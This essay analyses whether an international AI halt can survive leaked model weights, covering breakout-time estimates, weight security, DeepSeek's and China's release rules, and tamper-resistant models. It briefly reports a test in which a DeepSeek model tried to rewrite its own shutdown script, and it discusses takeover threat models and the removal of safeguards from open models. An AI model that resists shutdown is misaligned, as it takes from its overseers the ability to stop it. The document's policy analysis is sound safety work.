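As costs fall, small developers become able to build strong models, and a well-enforced halt would delay this. A leak would give a small developer such a model immediately, so the better a halt controls chips and research, the more delay a leak would undo. The developer would still need its own chips and methods to go beyond the leaked model.

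### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran (the JCPOA) was designed to keep the country a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran developed and deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges. By 2021 it could conceivably have produced a bomb's worth in a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

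A forum proposal from September 2026 applies the same idea to a halt on AI. It would set the limit on permitted models by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to develop them into a gravely dangerous one. "Gravely dangerous" covers models that could take control from humans, do AI research with full autonomy, or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks, such as with a new virus. A model that is safe in itself could therefore be over the limit if a violator could quickly develop it into a gravely dangerous one.

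The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, to give confidence that the true figure is at least one year, which would allow slow institutions time to react. Under the proposal, it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months. The margin is large because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, where each kilogram takes about the same work as the last.

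One proposal suggests that governments destroy the weights of at least GPT-6, Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1, though this is its author's gut instinct. The author argues that GPT-6 probably can't improve itself without people but would greatly speed up work toward AI that can. Destroying the weights would gain only limited time, because a violator could start again from the best open model, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind. The author thinks fully autonomous AI research is one to two years away at current rates, so the violator would need roughly 18 to 32 months in total, and the low end misses the proposal's target. Destroying the weights would not delay anyone who held a stolen copy.

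Limits on chips can make up some of the difference. The proposal suggests that allowing a stronger model but half as many chips might give about the same breakout time. If somebody released a model above the limit, the author would reduce the number of chips any one organisation could hold, so the halt would get stricter after a leak instead of ending. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could change the limits on compute and cluster size immediately, for 30 days unless the agreement's council objected.

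The comparison with Iran has two weaknesses. Inspectors could measure uranium, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how far a model is from being dangerous. AI breakout times could also be far shorter. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, Brundage considers it plausible that some important changes to a model could take hours, minutes or even seconds. But he says the most dangerous activities may take months or more, and that nobody knows yet.

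The authorities could estimate the breakout time during a halt by running a closely supervised project with as many chips as they thought a secret one might have. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, because it resembles the tests that security teams run against their own systems but could also create the danger it is meant to measure.

### Testing a halt against a leak

The test that follows is simple to state. A halt can stop a holder if

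breakout time > time to detect the holder + time to respond.

The catch-up sum estimates breakout time by dividing the distance to a dangerous model, in months of progress, by the holder's pace. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the test works. In each case, the best existing model leaks just as the halt begins.

| Leaked model | Distance | Holder's pace | Breakout time | Detect + respond | Result |
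|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, chips uncontrolled | 24 months | 0.5 | 48 months | 9 + 3 months | Passes by 36 months |
| Strong, chips uncontrolled | 6 months | 0.75 | 8 months | 9 + 3 months | Fails by 4 months |
| Strong, chips controlled | 6 months | 0.2 | 30 months | 15 + 3 months | Passes by 12 months |

The strong model shortens the breakout time because it is closer to being dangerous and does more of the holder's research. Controlling chips slows the holder down, but it also delays detection, since a smaller cluster is harder to find. Chip control is worthwhile only if it lengthens the breakout time more than the detection time, as it does here.

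If the true breakout times were a third of those in the table, the size of error the forum proposal allows for, the weak model would still pass, with a breakout time of 16 months against 12 months for detection and response. The strong model with controlled chips would fail, with 10 months against 18. If detection and response took 18 months, the estimated breakout time would have to be at least 54 months for a halt to pass despite such an error.

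Even a halt that fails the test may buy time. In the example that fails, the leaders would build the dangerous model after 6 months without a halt, and an undetected holder of the weights would build it after 8 months with one. That halt gains only two months and means that whoever ignored it gets the model first, which is probably worse than no halt at all. In the other two examples, a halt delays the model by two years, from 24 months to 48 and from 6 months to 30.

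### Why a halt can pass at first and fail later

The times in the test change during a halt. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind and gets much of its progress by learning from the leader. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But Gan assumes both sides keep building data centres, doubling their compute every six months, so a follower that broke the agreement later would catch up faster.

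| Months into the pause when the follower breaks it | Time to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who took ten months to detect a violation would catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, even though the leader's visible lead would be the same on both dates.

Gan also asks how long both countries would think the monitoring worth its cost. In his example, they would until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. He says these dates depend on inputs he chose, and they are not forecasts. His condition also requires only enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which would be far too often if success meant a catastrophe.

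A theft would put the follower level with the leader. Gan doesn't model theft, but he considers two countries with equal models and equal compute. Either could move ahead as soon as it broke the agreement, so the agreement holds only if a small lead is not decisive. In his example, the agreement would last until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage required a 12-month lead, but no agreement would be possible if it required only six months. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would be less dangerous than a rival with equal compute.

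This argument depends on compute continuing to grow. If a halt kept new chips from those who hold the weights, their old chips would wear out and their breakout times might lengthen, unless better methods made up for the loss. States inside the agreement are a harder case, because they could seize the chips in their own monitored data centres.

An end date would make the test easier to pass. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement end after five years. The proposed agreement includes a right to withdraw, largely because a state outside it would have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If a pause had only six months left and a violator needed eight, the others would be developing AI again before the violator succeeded. That helps countries that mainly fear falling behind, but it does nothing for the open-ended halt that Scher and colleagues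 want.

### Which leaks close the window

The number of holders with enough chips to improve the model also affects the result, because the authorities have to catch every one of them. If they had a 95% chance of catching each in time, they would have only a 36% chance of catching all of twenty. A public release of weights is therefore much worse than a theft by one state if many companies and governments have large clusters, but only slightly worse if almost nobody outside the halt has one.

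The verdicts below follow from the test and from what holders of the weights can do with different numbers of chips. "Controlled" means that inspectors monitor nearly all large clusters, including the holders', but cannot monitor small ones. A "nearly dangerous" model is one that could greatly speed up AI research or needs only modest further training to become dangerous.

| Leaked model | Holders | Large clusters | Is a halt still useful? |
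|---|---|---|---|
| Far from dangerous | One or many | Controlled | Yes, probably for years, until better methods make small clusters sufficient |
| Far from dangerous | One or many | Uncontrolled | Yes, but only to buy time, since a well-equipped holder can keep developing the model |
| Nearly dangerous | One state | Controlled | Yes, if inspectors can react faster than the state can seize its chips and finish the work |
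| Nearly dangerous | One state | Uncontrolled | Probably not, unless rivals learn of the theft early and can stop the work |
| Nearly dangerous | Many | Controlled | Yes, but with less certainty, as small holders can still use the model for research |
| Nearly dangerous | Many | Uncontrolled | No, because the fastest holder sets the date |
| Dangerous only in thousands of copies | One or many | Controlled | Yes, because running that many copies takes a large cluster |
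| Dangerous only in thousands of copies | One or many | Uncontrolled | No, if any holder has a large cluster |
| Dangerous in a few copies | One state | Either | Not against this model, though a halt could still prevent stronger ones if clusters are controlled |
| Dangerous in a few copies | Many | Either | Not against this model, and the authorities would have to rely on other defences |

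## What can be done beforehand to keep a later halt useful?

Once someone outside a halt has a copy of a model, almost no measure works on that copy, so the most useful preparations come earlier. Developers can protect their weights better, hold back the most dangerous ones, and try to make the weights they publish harder to misuse. Governments can start a halt before the most capable models exist. Most of this work is at an early stage, and some of it is unpopular with people who have good reasons to want open models.

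### What better security would take

The two leading American companies are at or just below SL3, which leaves them open to theft by a capable state. According to the RAND report that defined the levels, developers at SL4 and SL5 would keep the weights on a few isolated networks, with a physical limit on how much data could leave them. Special hardware would hold the weights and answer queries without exposing the file, much as banks keep encryption keys in sealed devices. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

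A physical limit on outgoing data works less well for a popular service, which needs a faster link. The text that 128 chips produce fits through a link so slow that copying a terabyte would take weeks. At DeepSeek's reported rate, ten thousand chips send about 39 megabytes per second, enough to copy a terabyte in seven hours. A large service would therefore have to limit each small group of chips separately and check that the output is really text.

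Tighter security also slows research, because staff can't move code and models around freely and fewer of them can work on the weights. If it slowed a company by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, security would make up for that loss, counting only the lead, by cutting the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The case for tighter security is stronger for unreleased models, because their lead over open ones is longer.

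A company that accepts this slowdown alone also loses ground to domestic rivals. If the nearest rival were two months behind, a 10% slowdown would let that rival catch up in 20 months. This is a good argument for a legal minimum that binds every company training models above some size. American companies would still lose some of their lead over foreign ones under a common rule, but complying would not put them at a disadvantage to each other.

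It is harder to say how much money the companies would need. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so even a security budget of 5% of that would be $2 billion. The company would pay all of it, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so companies left to themselves will probably spend too little. Governments could reasonably pay for the parts that only they can provide, such as intelligence about attackers and hardware that no company would develop alone. Taxpayers have less reason to cover ordinary precautions at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

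During a halt, it would matter much less that security work slows development, since nobody would be racing to train the next model. But if SL5 takes about five years to reach, according to one older estimate, a developer that started working towards it on the first day of a halt would leave its weights exposed for the first few years.

### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

Security measures don't stop weights from spreading when developers publish them. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which has published the weights of its main models, set conditions for doing so in a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models that outsiders can use. Exame's *IA chinesa pode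 barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model could rank poorly overall and still be among the best in one area.

| Level | Model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, approval by its ethics committee |
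| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek will consider releasing an L2 model's weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

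DeepSeek approves its online service and its downloadable weights separately, and it will test any model it plans to publish with the service's filters turned off. This is the right test because people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

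The policy is a change for DeepSeek. A year earlier, *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, found no mention of safety tests in the documents for DeepSeek-V3.2. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026), relying on Russian retellings, reports that as late as July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models. DeepSeek changed its position in five months and could change it again, and it has not said that it will withhold any particular model.

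DeepSeek also applies the policy to itself. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes an ethics committee of at least seven people from management and teams such as safety, legal and product. Outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may have no way to check it. The company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement.

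Because DeepSeek defines the levels by comparison, they move when other developers act. If another company published a model with frontier hacking skills, a DeepSeek model slightly behind it in hacking would count as L1, although a month earlier it might have been L2. This makes some sense, because one more model with an ability that everyone can already download adds little danger. But it ties DeepSeek's standard to that of the least careful developer.

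A halt would make the same rule stricter. If the leading closed models stopped improving and DeepSeek carried on, its models would reach the frontier within months, and every stronger model after that would be L3. DeepSeek would then have to show a safety margin just when a release would do most to undermine the halt. This would matter a good deal if DeepSeek kept to the policy, but as the only company with a better model to offer, it would be under strong commercial pressure to break it.

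### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has gone further than DeepSeek in one respect, because its proposed rules would bind every Chinese developer. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

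For large models, the licences would cover the weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft as applying to any model that crosses one of three thresholds:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety.

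The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer had also trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. With that condition, the rule might cover only a few leading models instead of most of them.

The training-compute threshold would not currently cover any models. The Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit, which is 100 times the cap in MIRI's draft. The size threshold of two trillion weights matters more, since Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models released since mid-2024 exceed it. But developers choose how large to make their models, and ChinaTalk warns that some may stay just below the threshold. A model with 1.9 trillion weights would take up 950 gigabytes at half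 a byte per weight and fit on sixteen H100s. The size rule exempts the models that a small group could most easily run, though some would still be covered because they rank in the top ten.

It is also unclear how much the rule would restrict open releases. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI controllable and prevent its misuse by non-state actors, but it promises streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. If the ministry grants those licences to almost everyone, the rule will mainly give it a record of releases. That record would still help a later halt, and the ministry could start refusing licences if government policy changed.

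The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so the weights of Kimi K3 would stay available. Its controls also apply to exports rather than training, so a Chinese company could still build a more capable model and run it at home. The draft would not stop the Chinese state from using that model.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, although it promised smaller versions (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*). In July it had promised to publish the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max (The Indian Express, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3*, 2026).

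Alibaba was already keeping flagship models closed for commercial reasons before the summer's security incidents, so this decision may not be a response to them, although the company did add stronger protections to the new model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the practice to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and connects it with Alibaba's target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Customers can run an open model anywhere, but they have to use Alibaba's service for a closed one.

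A commercial motive can keep weights private as effectively as a safety motive can, but it is less dependable because a company that closes its models to earn more will open them again when that pays better. It also gives the company little reason to keep the weights from a state, or to worry about smaller versions that can run on very few chips.

Neither Alibaba's decision nor DeepSeek's policy binds Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral or anyone else who publishes weights. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Those companies may have run more tests than they published, but outsiders can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

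### Weights that need approved hardware

If developers could tie weights to particular chips, a copied file would be useless anywhere else. The developer would encrypt the weights and give the key only to a chip that proved its identity and showed that it was running approved software. The chip would decrypt the weights inside protected memory, which even the machine's owner was not supposed to be able to read.

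Cloud providers already sell hardware with protected memory, but it is vulnerable to someone with physical access to it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys they could also fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. This is a serious problem when the holder is a state, which can put skilled engineers and its own laboratories to work on the chips.

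Hardware binding is poorly suited to open release because one person who extracts the plain weights can post them for everyone. If 1,000 people downloaded a protected model and each had an independent 0.1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. If each had a 1% chance, at least one success would be almost certain.

The method is more promising for closed models that run on customers' own machines. The Miqu weights leaked through an employee of one of Mistral's early customers, and an encrypted file would have made that much harder. It would also stop a thief who stole the file from storage but not the key. A thief who took over a running machine might still get both.

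Approved hardware gives power to whoever approves it. A chipmaker or a government could refuse keys to a competitor or a critic, or withdraw them later, so people who dislike closed models are unlikely to see approved hardware as a compromise.

### Models that resist harmful modification

Developers have also tried to make published models hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One approach trains a model to keep its refusals even when someone fine-tunes it, and another uses unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them. They call for more investment because they consider it too early to give up on the methods. They also note that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of open models from which users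 have removed the safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when it was included in their input.

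That is the best published result of its kind, but it needs comparing with the computation available to a holder. Training a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on 300 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at the usual six operations per active weight per token. Sixteen H100s could do that much arithmetic in an hour, if the model fitted in memory during training. MIRI's draft would allow 10²² FLOP without any report, enough for about 170 times as much text. The limit for such a holder is finding the text, which is hard for dangerous biology because little of it is public.

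Filtering training data should work less well against hacking, because finding software flaws takes much the same skills as writing good software. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only a little hacking ability after the company left cybersecurity data out of its training, which fits this.

Advocates of a halt worry most about a model's ability to do AI research. That ability is mostly skill at programming, mathematics and long tasks, which customers pay for and no developer will filter out. Resistance to modification could therefore reduce the harm a small group does with a published model, but it would do little to stop a well-equipped holder from using the model to build a better one.

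### Starting before the models exist

Nobody can steal or publish a model that doesn't exist yet. A halt that stops training protects more than one that only stops releases, because the weights of an unreleased model can still be stolen or leaked, and the developer's staff can use the model to speed up their own research.

Some companies have delayed training on their own. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to 刘. The delay gives the company two more months to secure its systems before there is a stronger model to steal. It would help a halt only if the halt began, or the security was ready, before training started.

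Announcing a halt's start date in advance would cause a rush to train and publish models before it. ChinaTalk points out this problem in China's draft controls, which exempt technology that is already public and so reward developers for publishing large models before the rules are final. A halt that let people keep existing models would have the same effect. With six months' notice, a company with 100,000 H100s could train a model on the scale of Grok 4, which takes about two months, and publish the weights.

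China's draft also offers a partial solution. The ministries gave companies until 15 November to comment, but required them to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Governments negotiating a halt could similarly freeze new weight releases and the largest training runs on the day they announce the talks, and let the freeze lapse if the talks fail.

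A temporary freeze would still depend on compliance, because inspectors would not yet be in place. Companies would also fight a freeze harder than registration, because it would stop work on models that had already cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. A short freeze with a fixed end would be easier for them to accept, and it only has to last as long as the talks.

### The case for open weights

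Many people oppose restrictions on open weights, and not only for commercial reasons. The most serious objection is that restrictions concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments have the strongest models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and politics. A halt would make this worse, because the same few organisations would keep the best models for as long as it lasted.

Users abroad already depend on Chinese developers. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, according to Jordamøn, though that figure seems high. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty that the draft controls create for Indian businesses. Such users can't make Alibaba publish its next model, but nobody can take away the one they have downloaded.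 They value this permanence, which also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

Advocates of restrictions can answer that open weights spread power less evenly than they seem to. A start-up with sixteen H100s can run a published frontier model, but a state with 100,000 can develop it further, so publishing the strongest model may help large states more than small companies. This is a good reply if the concern is who reaches superintelligence first, but it does not address the needs of a hospital or a small country that only wants a capable model it can control. Hosted access under fair terms would meet part of that need, and smaller open models would meet more of it.

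DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect how models behave, and strengthens society's defences. The claim about inspection is persuasive because researchers can test a downloaded model however they like, but need the company's permission to access a closed one. Government institutes could test closed weights inside the developers' secure sites, but independent academics would find this much harder to arrange, and companies might choose testers who were unlikely to embarrass them.

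Stopping legitimate releases might also push people who want to run strong models privately toward leaked copies, or toward distilled and renamed models. The authorities would then lose the public record of what existed and when it came out. That is a real drawback, but there would probably be fewer well-equipped holders, which would give the authorities a much better chance of catching all of them in time. Restricting only the most capable models would also leave most lawful users with something to download, so they would have less reason to look for a leaked copy.

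A scheduled release is one possible compromise. Developers would publish a closed model's weights after a fixed delay, perhaps a year or two, when defenders had had time to prepare and stronger closed models existed. This works reasonably well while developers keep building stronger models. It would fail during a halt, because releases would continue without stronger models to replace the published ones, and once the delay had passed, the best models would all be public. The schedule would need a clause suspending it when a halt began, or a capability limit that applied whatever the date.

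The two sides agree on more than their argument over openness suggests. DeepSeek still defends open weights but now accepts that some models may be too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues worry about misuse but want openness to survive, and they fear that one serious incident could end it. Both favour testing before release, including tests that assume someone will remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open model gpt-oss. It delayed the release and trained a copy for malicious tasks before deciding that publication would not add substantially to existing dangers. Neither side has an obvious reason to oppose stronger protection for unpublished weights, or better defences against hacking and biological attacks.

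The main disagreement is about who should decide whether a model can be released. Each developer now sets its own limit and judges its own compliance. Özcan and colleagues want common standards with clear thresholds for release. Those would constrain careless developers as well as careful ones, but a government that can forbid publication can also use that power to protect its favourite companies. An independent testing body that published its reasons would reduce that risk, and it would have to be working before a dangerous model was ready for release.
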